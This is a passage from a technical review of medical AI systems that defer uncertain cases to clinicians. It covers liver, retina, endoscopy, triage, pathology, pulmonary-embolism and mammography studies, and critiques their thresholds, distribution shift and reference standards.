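Verboom's team set the thresholds on one group of women and tested them on another from the same programme, so this was an internal test. Verboom told AJMC (2025), a journal on managed care, that the numbers probably would not carry over exactly to other countries, though the method might. She also told RSNA that the field is not yet ready to send women home without a radiologist looking at their mammograms.

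Unlike the original CoDoC work, the liver study by Zheng and colleagues applied a deferral rule tuned at one hospital to others. The software estimates the stage of liver scarring from a CT scan, on a five-stage scale. The team tuned the rule on 125 patients in Changchun, then tested the system on later patients there and at hospitals in Lanzhou and Chengdu. They measured accuracy with the Obuchowski index, a version of the area under the ROC curve for diseases with several stages.

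| | Changchun | Lanzhou | Chengdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 192 | 99 | 50 |
| Deferred to radiologists | 36 (18.8%) | 26 (26.3%) | 4 (8.0%) |
| Deferrals that improved the verdict | 23 | 19 | 3 |
| Index, software alone | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Index, radiologists alone | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Index, software with deferral | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The system with deferral was at least as accurate as the radiologists at both new hospitals, and most deferrals helped, but the differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. The deferral rate was far less stable than the accuracy. Under the same rule, the system deferred more than three times as large a share of patients in Lanzhou as in Chengdu, so a hospital could not have used the rate in Changchun to plan its radiologists' time.

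However, the software adjusted some of its internal settings to the local scans at each new hospital, without using any diagnoses. Before this adjustment, the index for the software alone was only 0.81 in Lanzhou and 0.73 in Chengdu. The adjustment makes the software's predictions more certain, which tends to push scores away from the middle and can reduce deferrals whether or not the predictions are right. That might help explain why Chengdu had only four deferrals, although deferrals rose in Lanzhou despite the same adjustment. Running the deferral rule on the unadjusted scores would show how much the adjustment changed the number of deferrals.

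## Laboratory tests of uncertainty scores on unfamiliar cases

In the replays, deferral worked because the software's middling scores marked the cases it was most likely to get wrong. This link can weaken when the data change. To test it, researchers run a model on public images or records that differ from its training data or that they have deliberately altered. They then check whether the cases with uncertain scores are still the ones it gets wrong. No clinicians take part, so the results cover only the cases the software does not defer.

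### Where an uncertainty score comes from

The simplest score comes from the model's own output. The last step of a classification network, called softmax, turns its raw outputs into numbers that add up to 1 and serve as probabilities. With two possible verdicts, the model is least certain when the probability of disease is 0.5, so one possible score is:

uncertainty = 1 − 2 × |probability − 0.5|

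A probability of 0.9 gives an uncertainty of 0.2, and a probability of 0.5 gives 1. Entropy, which Verboom's team used for mammograms, ranks cases in the same order as this score when there are two possible verdicts.

Because a single network can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar images, most other methods collect several answers for the same case:

- An ensemble consists of several networks, trained from different random starting points or on different parts of the data.
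- Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units, normally only during training. If developers leave it on and run the same image 10 or 20 times, the answers vary a little.
- A Bayesian neural network learns a range of plausible values for each of its internal weights and draws a new set of weights for each run. A method called SWAG does something similar, using the values the weights passed through during training.
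- With a language model, developers can repeat the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and count how often the answers agree.

How developers combine the answers also matters. Suppose five networks each give one scan a probability of 0.5, and give a second scan 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. Both scans average 0.5, so the entropy of the average is at its maximum for both. The variance is zero for the first scan and 0.128 for the second. A rule that defers cases with high variance would not defer the first scan, although every network gave it the most uncertain probability possible.

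### Brain MRI without a change of data

*Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (Sharma, 2026) shows that such a score can work well on familiar images. Sharma trained two types of network to sort brain MRI images into three tumour types or "no tumour", then ran each of the 1,112 test images through the network 20 times with dropout on. The uncertainty score was the entropy of the average prediction.

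Without deferral, the networks were right on 96.2% and 96.4% of images. After deferring the most uncertain 5%, both were right on 98.0% of the rest. These figures imply that the first network was wrong on about 21 of the 56 deferred images (38%), compared with 2% of the retained ones, so deferral caught about half of its errors.

Accuracy was hard to measure reliably even on familiar data. A third of the 7,200 images in the public collection were near-copies of others. Sharma first split the files at random, which put copies of training images in the test set, and accuracy reached 98.9%. The reported figures come from a split that kept near-copies together, but the files carry no patient identifiers, so different images of one patient could still be in both the training and test sets.

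Sharma also planned a test on unfamiliar images but did not run it because no suitable set was available. The collection does not record which hospitals or scanners its images came from. The result therefore supports using the rule on more images of the same kind, but does not show how it would perform on images from a new scanner.

### Seven deferral methods on photographs of the retina

In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) ran tests on unfamiliar images. They expected uncertainty scores to work better on new data than learned deferral, because a model that learns when to defer may pick up patterns specific to its training images.

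They used 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, a disease that gradually destroys nerve fibres in the eye. Five methods estimated uncertainty, using softmax, an ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG or a Bayesian network, and deferred the images with high uncertainty. Two other methods learned when to defer. One was a single network with "defer" as a third possible answer. The other, which Liu and colleagues had developed on hospital records, fed an ensemble's outputs and uncertainty into a small second network that either gave a diagnosis or deferred. Both learned from a preset penalty for deferring, not from clinicians' verdicts.

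The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on the images that were not deferred. If a method defers the images most likely to be misclassified, this figure rises as more images are deferred.

On familiar images, it rose for softmax, SWAG and the Bayesian network. For Monte Carlo dropout it fell steadily, the opposite of Sharma's result. One possible reason is that Wundram and Baumgartner used the variance of ten runs, so an image counts as certain if every run gives it 0.5. The disease and the mix of cases also differed, so the cause is unclear from these two studies. They do show that a method's name is a poor guide to how its deferral rule will perform.

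The two learned methods did well when they deferred few images, but their results on retained images got worse once one deferred more than about 15% of images and the other more than about 40%. The method with the second network had learned a shortcut, deferring mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have judged them correctly. A clinician would still see much of the glaucoma, so this is not the worst failure for patients, but deferral then flags disease instead of cases where the software is likely to be wrong. The glaucoma left among the retained images is presumably the kind the software did not detect.

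Most of the uncertainty scores were very close to zero, and a small change in the threshold sometimes made the software defer every image. The Bayesian network was the most sensitive to such changes, with thresholds that differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place.

When the threshold is locked, a small shift in scores can greatly change how many images the software defers. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 images, 950 have scores between 0.0001 and 0.0002, the other 50 score above 0.001, and the software defers any image that scores 0.0003 or higher. It defers 50 images. If a new camera raises every score by 0.0002, it defers all 1,000.

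Wundram and Baumgartner added blur or random noise to the test photographs to make them unfamiliar. Blur made little difference to most methods. With noise, only SWAG and the Bayesian network still improved as they deferred more. The method with the second network got worse at every deferral rate, so it was deferring images it had right and keeping ones it had wrong. The other learned method sometimes deferred fewer images when the penalty for deferring was lower. These results support the team's expectation, though they come from one dataset and only two learned methods.

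The most worrying result came from real photographs taken with a camera that was absent from the training data. None of the seven models could recognise glaucoma in them. The areas under the ROC curve ranged from 0.41 to 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing. The ensemble had been the best model on familiar images, with an area of 0.85, but it found only 4% of the glaucoma taken with the new camera. (The percentages fit a set with just 24 glaucoma images, so 4% would be one of them.)

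Wundram and Baumgartner did not test deferral on these photographs because they considered it meaningless with such poor models. That makes sense for comparing accuracy on retained images, but a hospital would want to know how many of the photographs a locked threshold would have deferred. If it had deferred nearly all of them, the new camera would have made more work for the clinicians. If it had deferred only a few, the ensemble would have cleared almost every patient with glaucoma.

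### Endoscopy images at unfamiliar resolutions

Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, measured deferral on real images that differed from the training images. They trained an ensemble of five networks to tell abnormal from normal images of the digestive tract, using 837 images that all had the same resolution, and tested it on 5,909 images with other resolutions.

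The area under the ROC curve was 0.723, compared with 0.994 when the team divided the same collection at random. Sensitivity fell from 94.5% to 41.7%, so the ensemble missed more than half of the abnormal images. The team then deferred the images with the highest entropy:

| Coverage | Retained images | Deferred images | Accuracy on retained images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,909 | 0 | 68.3% |
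| 75% | 4,432 | 1,477 | 72.7% |
| 50% | 2,954 | 2,955 | 77.5% |
| 25% | 1,477 | 4,432 | 85.2% |

Under the shift, wrong verdicts were still more uncertain than correct ones on average, but the gap was smaller. On the random split, average entropy was 0.10 for correct verdicts and 0.51 for wrong ones. Under the shift, it was 0.29 for correct verdicts and 0.41 for wrong ones, so many wrong verdicts looked at least as certain as correct ones.

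Most of the improvement in accuracy came from normal images. At 25% coverage, specificity on retained images was 98.5%, but sensitivity was only 61.1%. Together with the accuracy of 85.2%, these figures imply that about 525 of the retained images were abnormal and that the ensemble missed about 200 of them, even though these were among the verdicts it was most confident in. If specialists read all 4,432 deferred images, three quarters of the total, without making a mistake, the whole system would still find only about 92% of the abnormal images.

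The choice of uncertainty score made little difference to accuracy. At 25% coverage, accuracy was 84.3% using the softmax output of a single network, less than a percentage point lower than using the ensemble's entropy. Recalibrating the ensemble by dividing its raw outputs by a constant of about 3 reduced the calibration error from 0.17 to 0.04, but it left the images in the same order of uncertainty, so a hospital that deferred a fixed share of images would still defer the same ones.

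The choice of uncertain images was at least sensible, since entropy was highest for the mildest grades of ulcerative colitis, which experts also tend to disagree about. Entropy was lowest for severe inflammation of the oesophagus.

Resolution explains only part of the drop in performance. The random split had several thousand training images instead of 837, and the different resolutions may correspond to different devices or parts of the body. The images also aren't labelled by patient, so the random split may have put images of the same patient in both the training and test sets, which would make 0.994 an overestimate. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues call their design a stress test and acknowledge that it can't replace validation at other centres.

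### Uncertainty about records and descriptions

Some systems work from patient records, where information may be missing or contradictory. In emergency departments, triage means giving each patient one of five levels of urgency. *CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts this level from vital signs, other intake data and a short text with the patient's complaint. One network processes the numbers and another processes the text. The confidence score combines how complete the information is, how certain each network's prediction is and how well the two predictions agree. If the score is below a threshold, the system defers the patient for further assessment.

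The most dangerous error is under-triage, which means giving a patient too low a level of urgency. In MIMIC-IV-ED, a dataset of 418,100 emergency visits, the under-triage rate was 9.6% when the system deferred no patients. When it deferred a fifth of them to clinicians, the rate among the patients it retained was 4.7%. In another dataset, MC-MED, the rate fell from 11.2% to 5.3%, but 17.1% of the retained patients still received a level that was too low or too high. The team trained a separate version of the system on each dataset, so the results show that the method works on both, but they don't show that a trained system can move from one emergency department to another.

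Qiang and colleagues also deliberately damaged the records by hiding half of the numerical data or deleting half of the words. In both cases, the system's reliability score for the damaged source fell. The fall was almost inevitable for the numerical data, because that score is the weighted share of values that are present. A faulty blood pressure reading therefore counts as fully reliable if somebody has entered it.

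A more informative test replaced the patient's complaint with one from a patient at a different urgency level. The disagreement between the two networks separated the altered records from the genuine ones with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.8 on both datasets. Comparing two independent sources can therefore reveal an error that neither would reveal alone. A hospital with poor records would also need to know how many of the retained patients received a wrong urgency level when the records were damaged, but the team did not report this.

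*ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, 2026) uses a general-purpose language model to judge whether a lung nodule is malignant. The model receives a one-sentence description of the nodule, without the scan. The sentence gives the nodule's diameter, its position and eight features such as the sharpness of its margin. The model then outputs its confidence that the nodule is malignant, and a correction fitted on other nodules converts this confidence into a probability. If the probability is between 0.22 and 0.78, the system "defers" the case to a network trained on scans rather than to a clinician.

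The language model decided 76.5% of the 955 nodules itself. With the same limits but uncorrected confidence, it would have decided only 65.5%. Together, the language model and the specialist network were right on 86.9% of nodules, compared with 83.0% for the language model alone and 85.1% for the specialist network alone.

There are several reasons to expect worse results in a hospital. Radiologists had already looked at each nodule and rated its features, so this kind of triage begins after much of the reading is done. The reference standard was radiologists' opinions on malignancy, with no biopsies. Islam and colleagues left out nodules that the radiologists had rated as indeterminate, which are the cases that deferral is for.

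In one check, they replaced the features with their opposites, so that a smooth nodule became a spiky one. A model that relied mainly on those features should then have ranked benign nodules above malignant ones, but the area under the ROC curve fell only from 0.91 to 0.82. Most likely, the model relied heavily on the diameter, which seems to have stayed in the description. If so, a hospital that consistently measures nodules as too large or too small would pass that error directly to the language model.

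Islam and colleagues also provide a guarantee on the error rate of the combined system. In each round of testing they had 191 nodules, and with 95% confidence the true error rate is at most:

observed error rate + √(ln 20 ÷ (2 × 191)) = observed error rate + 8.9 percentage points

The average observed rate was 13.1%, which gives a limit of 21.9% after rounding. Like the guarantees for selective classification, this limit doesn't cover new hospitals. It also holds only if the threshold is chosen without using the test cases, but the team chose theirs from the pooled results of all the rounds.

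### Certifying a deferral rule on local cases

A hospital can test whether its own cases support deferral before letting the software decide any of them. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with such a test built in. One of the paper's two joint first authors works for Mindray, a medical device maker.

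A small language model acts as the doctor, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and submitting a diagnosis. The same model then receives the evidence without the diagnosis or the reasoning behind it, and uses a five-step scale to judge whether the evidence is sufficient for a diagnosis. The system converts the probabilities the model assigns to the five answers into a score between 0 and 1. Hiding the diagnosis and reasoning stops a persuasive but wrong argument from raising the score.

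The model correctly diagnosed 84.0% of 551 cases of common acute illness, and 98.9% of the half with the highest scores. Running the whole consultation five times and keeping the half with the most consistent diagnoses also gave 98.9%, but took five times the computing. Selecting half the cases by the probabilities of the words in the diagnosis gave only 89.8%. When the model stated its confidence as a number, it gave either 0.95 or 1.0 in more than 60% of cases, so no threshold could separate the better half.

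Certification works in four steps:

1. The hospital collects 120 to 300 cases with known diagnoses.
2. It sets the threshold so that the software keeps the half with the highest scores, then locks it.
3. It counts the correct diagnoses among the retained cases and calculates a lower confidence limit, a figure that the true share of correct diagnoses should exceed with 95% confidence.
4. If the limit is at least 95%, the software may decide cases that score above the threshold. If not, the hospital repeats the test with five runs per case, and if that fails too, clinicians review every case.

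The test is strict because it uses the lower limit. Of 300 cases, the software keeps 150. If it makes three errors on those, the lower limit is 95.1%, which passes. If it makes four, the lower limit is 94.2%, which fails, even though 97.3% of the diagnoses were correct. If the hospital required a lower limit of 98%, a single error would fail the test.

Qiu and colleagues simulated the procedure 200 times for each group of cases, each time choosing the calibration cases at random and testing the result on the rest.

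| Cases | Correct among the retained half, one run | Simulations in which clinicians review everything |
|---|---|---|
| Common acute illnesses | 98.9% | 1% |
| Acute abdominal pain | 96.7% | 0.5% |
| Liver cancer | 98.9% | 72% |
| Nine specialties | 55.5% | 100% |

For abdominal pain, most simulations passed only after switching to five runs. In 3.5% of the simulations, the software passed on the calibration cases but fell short of 95% on the others. No other group in the table had such a false pass. The nine specialties failed even with the requirement lowered to 90%, and larger language models did not change that.

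For liver cancer, this caution meant that clinicians would have reviewed about 86% of cases on average, compared with 50% if the software had always passed. The software's diagnoses were as accurate as for the acute illnesses, but the calibration set had only 120 cases. The software kept 60 of them, and one error among 60 is enough to fail. The 98.9% corresponds to one error among 91 retained cases, so passing must have depended largely on whether the misdiagnosed patient was in the calibration set. Qiu and colleagues did not measure how long a review takes.

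In the same liver cases, repeated sampling missed some errors when the records were incomplete. When the team removed the radiologists' conclusions, accuracy on the retained half fell from 98.9% to 94.5%, and without any imaging reports it fell to 84.6%. Several of these errors recurred across runs because each run started from the same incomplete evidence. Comparing runs detects errors that come from chance in the model's reasoning, but not errors caused by the evidence.

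A change in the mix of patients had a similar effect. In the original group, 14% of patients had a rarer liver cancer that was harder for the model. When the team added patients until that share reached 37%, accuracy on the retained half fell to 88.3%, even with the full records. Certification on local cases would normally detect such a difference between two hospitals, but it can't detect one that develops after the hospital has collected its calibration cases.

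### What public datasets can show about a hospital

A failure on public data is more informative than a success. If a deferral rule keeps images it should send to a clinician as soon as someone adds noise, a hospital has good reason to avoid it. But a rule that still works when noise is added may fail on images from a new camera, which are a much harder test, as the retinal photographs showed.

Most of these tests also give the software an advantage it wouldn't have in a hospital. Kiani Kalejahi et al. and Sharma ranked the test images by uncertainty and then deferred a chosen share, so the deferral rate always matched the one they chose. A hospital receives patients one at a time and has to use a threshold set earlier, which may defer almost nobody or almost everybody. Researchers could measure this by setting a threshold on one public dataset and counting the cases it defers in another.

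The selection of cases also makes these results harder to apply to hospitals. Sharma's collection had equal numbers of images in each class, whereas most patients in hospital screening are healthy. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues left out categories they considered ambiguous, but hospitals have to deal with ambiguous cases.

Several tests can also draw on the same hospital records. Qiu and colleagues' acute illness and abdominal pain cases both come from MIMIC-IV, and the larger of the two datasets behind CRS-Triage comes from the same family of records. Good results on all three are therefore weaker evidence about other hospitals than good results from three unrelated sources would be.

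Public datasets are therefore most useful for narrowing the choice of methods. A hospital can't use them to predict how many cases the system would defer to its own clinicians.

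## Prospective trials and routine use at several hospitals

A silent trial tests the software on patients who arrive one at a time, with a threshold set in advance. Most of the laboratory tests left out these conditions. Clinicians diagnose the patients as usual without seeing the software's output, so they also find disease in patients the software would have cleared.

### Breast biopsies under a locked threshold

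*A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of BRAVE, a model that analyses microscope slides of breast tissue. The trial covered 1,558 patients at three hospitals. For each task, the team used older cases to find the highest threshold below which no case was positive (a negative predictive value of 100%). They then applied this fixed threshold to consecutive new patients.

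One task was to predict HER2 status from an ordinary biopsy slide. HER2 is a protein that some breast cancers make in excess and that several drugs target, and pathologists normally need a special stain to measure it. BRAVE cleared 23 of 112 patients (20.5%), one of whom had a HER2-positive cancer, giving a negative predictive value of 95.7%. The team had developed the HER2 model on cases from a different hospital, although this hospital had supplied cases for other BRAVE models.

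The samples are too small to show whether the fall from 100% to 95.7% reflects a real loss of accuracy. BRAVE made no errors among the 27 patients it cleared in the older test cases, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 13%. Its one error among 23 patients in the new cases is compatible with a rate anywhere from almost zero to 22%. The reference standard also changed, from HER2 results on the tumour removed at surgery to results on the biopsy.

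The trial tested clearing on three other tasks. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages. Frozen sections are slides that pathologists examine during an operation.

| Task | Hospital | Patients | Cleared | Positive cases wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HER2 in biopsies | New to the model | 112 | 23 | 1 of 36 |
| Cancer in biopsies | Development hospital | 882 | 678 | 32 of 212 |
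| Cancer in frozen sections | Development hospital | 107 | 75 | 2 of 25 |
| Tumour type after surgery | New to the model | 156 | 123 | 0 of 3 |

The last row has a perfect negative predictive value but is weak evidence, because only three patients had the tumour type that counted as positive.

The biopsy result is the most worrying because BRAVE cleared 32 of the 212 cancers, or 15%. If pathologists had skipped the cleared biopsies, whole-system sensitivity could not have exceeded 85%, even if they had found every other cancer. Xu and colleagues describe the cleared cases as ones that pathologists could safely exclude from review, and report a negative predictive value of 95.3%. That value is high mainly because three quarters of the biopsies were benign.

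This happened at the hospital that had supplied the development cases, so a new scanner or a new population can't be the whole explanation. Bad luck in setting the threshold is also unlikely to explain it. The older test cases included about 27 cancers, judging by how the team divided its data. If the new cancers had resembled them, each would have had a 1 in 28 chance of scoring below all 27, and BRAVE would have cleared 7 or 8 of the 212 on average. It would have cleared 32 or more only about 2% of the time.

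A more likely cause is the choice of development cases. All 838 had one of three diagnoses: a common benign lump, a benign overgrowth of duct cells, or the most common invasive cancer. The new patients were included consecutively, whatever their diagnosis. The published counts suggest that 236 of the 882 new cases had other diagnoses, 52 of them cancers. A hospital that receives a BRAVE-like system should therefore ask which diagnoses the developers left out.

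BRAVE also had an upper threshold for biopsies, above which it flagged cases for priority assessment. It did not classify cases between the two thresholds, which amounts to deferral. On the older test cases, 3.6% of biopsies fell between the thresholds. In the trial, 22.4% did, and the share above the upper threshold dropped from 13.1% to 0.7%. A laboratory that had planned its staffing around the older figure would have had about six times as many deferred cases as expected.

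Thresholds were similarly unstable in retrospective data. Xu and colleagues used a public collection of cases to set thresholds for deciding which patients should have a genetic test, then applied them to a second collection. A threshold meant to select 30% of patients selected 56.5%, and one meant to select 10% selected 2.8%.

*AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (da Silva, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for a Brazilian trial of software that looks for several findings on chest X-rays, including atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. For atelectasis, the area under the ROC curve was 0.77 in the internal test and 0.81 in the external one, so the software ranked patients about equally well in both. But sensitivity fell from 88% to 55%, and specificity rose from 49% to 87%. The software missed about one case in eight in the internal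 test and almost half in the external one, a change that can't be seen by comparing only the areas under the curve.

### Lung pathology cutoffs chosen on the trial's own patients

Hao Chen of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology led the BRAVE study and a similar one on lung tissue, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The lung study tested the PulmoFoundation model on 1,357 consecutive patients at Nanfang Hospital in Guangzhou. Although these patients were new, the hospital had also supplied cases for developing the model. The team did not retrain the model during the study and generated its predictions before the final diagnoses were known.

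Guo and colleagues, however, fixed only the required positive predictive value (the share of flagged cases that are really positive) in advance, not the thresholds. They required 99% for cancer in biopsies and frozen sections, and 95% for each of five protein stains. They then used the new patients' own results to select the lowest threshold that met each requirement. The paper calls these thresholds "locked", but the team chose them after seeing the results.

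| Workflow | Cases or stain orders | Above the cutoff | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in biopsies | 250 | 172 | 0 |
| Cancer in frozen sections | 271 | 225 | 2 |
| Protein stains | 726 | 323 | 11 |

The positive predictive values were bound to meet the requirement, because the team would have rejected any cutoff that failed. BRAVE's thresholds were tested on new patients, and some failed, but PulmoFoundation's cutoffs have not yet had such a test. The share of cases above the cutoff is probably optimistic too, since choosing a cutoff this way exploits chance gaps in the scores. Elsewhere in the paper, Guo and colleagues more fairly describe the cutoffs as candidates for future deployment and external recalibration.

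Even if the model behaved identically at another hospital, the 99% might not hold. In the frozen sections, 223 of the 271 cases were both above the cutoff and malignant, so at most 48 cases were benign, and 2 of those were above the cutoff. The false-positive rate was therefore at least 4.2%. At a hospital where only half the cases are malignant, the positive predictive value would be at most:

1 ÷ (1 + 0.042) = 96%

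That is the result if the model finds every cancer, and the figure is lower if it misses any. The same cutoff would then fail the requirement only because cancer is less common there.

Guo and colleagues also use "deferral" for cases in which the model has given a verdict, which is almost the opposite of its meaning in this reference. For biopsies and frozen sections, the deferred cases are those in which the model is confident of cancer, and the first pathologist signs them out without a second pathologist's review. For protein stains, the laboratory postpones or skips a stain whose result the model can predict. The 83.0% of frozen sections "deferred" is therefore work that pathologists would save.

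The same study provides one measure of how well accuracy carries over. The model predicted from the main tumour whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. Its area under the ROC curve fell from 0.975 in the earlier internal test to 0.849 in the new patients. The model wrongly predicted spread in 95 of 300 patients whose nodes were clear.

The errors depended heavily on the type of tumour. The model raised a false alarm in 4 of 107 patients with adenocarcinomas that had barely begun to invade, but in 62 of 151 with fully invasive ones. A hospital with a screening programme, which sees many early tumours, would therefore get far fewer false alarms than one that mainly treats advanced disease.

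### A clot detector that radiologists could see

In routine use, clinicians see the software's output, which can influence the diagnosis that researchers later use to judge the software. Mansuri and colleagues studied two programs from the company Aidoc in a health system with 17 facilities. One looks for pulmonary embolism on CT scans that doctors ordered to check for it. The other looks for unsuspected clots on chest or abdominal CT scans that doctors ordered for other reasons.

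| | Suspected clots | Unsuspected clots |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 30,678 | 37,191 |
| Scans with a clot | 3,279 | 457 |
| Sensitivity | 86.8% | 73.5% |
| Specificity | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Sensitivity in the filing with US regulators | 94.9% | 89.7% |

Both programs give a yes or no for every scan and never defer, and a radiologist reads every scan. The study is still useful because it shows how a fixed product performs on a much wider range of patients than the 499 cases in the maker's filing for the first program.

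That program found 89.7% of acute clots and 65.3% of older ones. It found 95.2% of clots when both lungs were affected, but only 70.5% when they were in the left lung alone. Sensitivity varied much less between emergency patients (87.3%), inpatients (86.5%) and outpatients (83.7%). The lowest sensitivity for any combination of age and setting was 77.1%, in outpatients aged 40 to 65, but that figure is based on only 83 patients with clots.

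The main results combine all 17 facilities and all scanners, although a study of this size could have shown how much accuracy varies between hospitals that use the same product. An overall sensitivity of 86.8% is compatible with similar results everywhere or with one small facility where the program misses half the clots. All 17 facilities also belong to one academic health system, so they probably have more in common than 17 unrelated hospitals would.

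The reference standard came from the radiologists' reports, which a language model used to label each scan as showing a clot or not. Its labels matched those of human experts on 97% of a sample of reports. The larger concern is that the radiologists had seen the program's flag before writing their reports.

Suppose 100 patients have clots and the program flags 80 of them. Without the program, radiologists would find 70 of those 80 and 15 of the other 20. The flags prompt them to look again, and they now find all 80, plus the same 15. The reports contain 95 clots, of which the program flagged 80, so its sensitivity appears to be 84% when it is really 80%. The 5 clots that the program and the radiologists both missed count as correct negatives.

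For this reason, Mansuri and colleagues expect the bias to favour the program. They consider it implausible that a radiologist who had seen a clot would dismiss it because the program had not flagged it. That seems right for an obvious clot but is less certain for a faint one, since a radiologist in doubt might take the missing flag as reassurance. The reference standard would then omit the clot, and the program would again look better than it is.

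The study included a partial check on 1,225 patients who had a routine CT scan and then a dedicated clot scan within 30 days. The report on the routine scan had mentioned a definite or possible clot in 91 of them, and the clot scan confirmed it in 61. The program had flagged 42 of those 61, or 69%.

The first reports for the other 1,134 patients mentioned no clot, so any clot that both the radiologist and the program missed would be in this group. Mansuri and colleagues compare the program's results for these patients only with the first report, not with the second scan. Counting the clots on the second scans would give a rough upper limit on the number missed, since some might have formed after the first scan.

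### German screening after the replay

The decision-referral design that Leibig and colleagues had tested on past cases later went into routine use. In the PRAIM study, Eisemann and colleagues (2025) followed 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites, 260,739 of whom had their mammograms read with AI support. Radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the AI viewer, and an exam counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers used it.

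| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Among 10,000 women, that is about 10 more cancers detected and 9 fewer recalls. The increase in detection was 17.6%, with a confidence interval from 5.7% to 30.8%. This is strong evidence that radiologists at a range of sites can use such a system without recalling more women. It is less conclusive than a randomised trial because the radiologists chose when to use the AI. The team adjusted for recorded differences between the groups, but unrecorded differences could still have affected the results.

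In PRAIM, radiologists still read the exams that the software had tagged as normal, so the study did not test clearing exams without a radiologist. The tag could still have made radiologists faster or less attentive. The software also warned them when they called a suspicious exam normal, and these warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Part of the benefit therefore came from a second look at flagged exams rather than from clearing.

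The 20 cancers described earlier, among exams tagged as normal, are only those that radiologists caught despite the tag. Another 146,859 tagged exams never reached a consensus conference and ended with a normal result and no further test. If one in 1,000 of those women had an undetected cancer, that would add 147 cancers, about seven times the 20 that were caught.

Data on interval cancers, which surface between two screening rounds, would reveal some of these, but the results published in 2025 do not include them. Until those data are available, PRAIM provides much stronger evidence for using AI to assist two readers than for leaving exams unread when the AI classifies them as normal.

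### Images the software cannot read

A system may also have to hand over a case because the image is too poor to analyse. How often these forced deferrals happen depends on the camera, the room, the staff and the patient's eyes or breathing, so it can differ between hospitals even if the disease and the model's accuracy on good images are the same.

In 2018, Abràmoff and colleagues published a trial of IDx-DR, a system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a specialist. The trial took place at 10 primary care sites and led US regulators to approve the system. Of 852 people with a usable reference diagnosis, the system gave a result for 819 and none for the other 33 (3.9%). Among those with a result, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%.

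In 2020, Beede and colleagues described the use of a different system, from Google, in 11 Thai clinics. It rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms that were not dark enough, and patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist, which meant a long journey for some. Some nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images in which they could see no disease.

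The two rates aren't directly comparable, because one counts people and the other counts images, the systems were different, and staff in the American trial could repeat a photograph or widen the pupil with eye drops. But the difference would matter a great deal to a clinic. Suppose the system in the 1,000-patient example can't read the images of 4% of patients and defers 28% of the rest, as before. It then defers 40 patients for poor images and 269 for uncertainty, or 309 in all. If it can't read the images of 21%, it defers 210 for poor images and 221 for uncertainty. That total of 431 is over 50% more than the 280 in the original example.

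More recent figures from CT are closer to the Thai ones. Mansuri and colleagues started with 40,490 scans for suspected clots. Radiologists had described 8,127 (20.1%) as inadequate for a confident assessment, most often because the contrast dye was badly timed. In another 1,685 (4.2%), the report neither confirmed nor ruled out a clot. The program processed both groups, but the team left them out of the accuracy calculation because they had no reliable diagnosis. The 86.8% sensitivity therefore applies to about three quarters of the scans the program received.

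Ideally, a program with deferral would pass most of those 9,812 scans to a radiologist. The study doesn't show whether one would, because this program cannot defer. The scans that are difficult for radiologists also may not be the same ones that are difficult for the software.

Other studies exclude poor images at the outset. Xu and colleagues excluded slides with severe image corruption or no interpretable tissue. The Brazilian trial will exclude X-rays below a minimum quality and those printed on plain paper. Such exclusions are reasonable for measuring the software's accuracy on usable images, but they make the deferral rate look lower than it would be in a clinic, where a patient with a bad image still needs a diagnosis.

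### Missed disease among cleared patients

Patients whom a system flags or defers usually have further tests, so their true condition becomes known. Cleared patients usually go home. If a hospital gives the reference test only to flagged and deferred patients, it can't measure the system's sensitivity, because it doesn't know how many of the cleared patients had the disease.

Giving a reference test only to flagged and deferred patients can hide missed cases, as the invented Hospital B from the section on theory shows. With this approach, the original hospital finds 98 of its 100 cases of disease and Hospital B finds 88. A manager at Hospital B would probably conclude that the disease was a little less common there.

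A study can avoid this problem to the extent that it checks the patients the software clears. In the BRAVE trial, a pathologist examined every biopsy without seeing the software's result, which revealed the 32 missed cancers. In routine use of the same system, with cleared biopsies left unread, those cancers would not have been counted. The Brazilian trial will also compare every eligible X-ray with the opinion of thoracic radiologists, whatever the software finds. Its results are due by January 2027, but they will provide little evidence about clearing or deferral because the trial tests whether software helps general practitioners read X-rays.

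An independent reading by a clinician is still an imperfect reference for images, because a study counts a patient as healthy if a clot or tumour is too faint for both the radiologist and the software to detect. This matters more when researchers want to know how much disease the whole system misses than when they want to know whether the software would miss disease that clinicians now find.

In cancer screening, follow-up can recover part of the missing information. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a retrospective Norwegian study of 30,724 exams with tomosynthesis. The software's area under the ROC curve was 0.93 for screen-detected and interval cancers combined. In a simulation where radiologists did not read the low-risk exams, their reading workload fell by about 70% and the system missed 2.7% of the screen-detected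 cancers.

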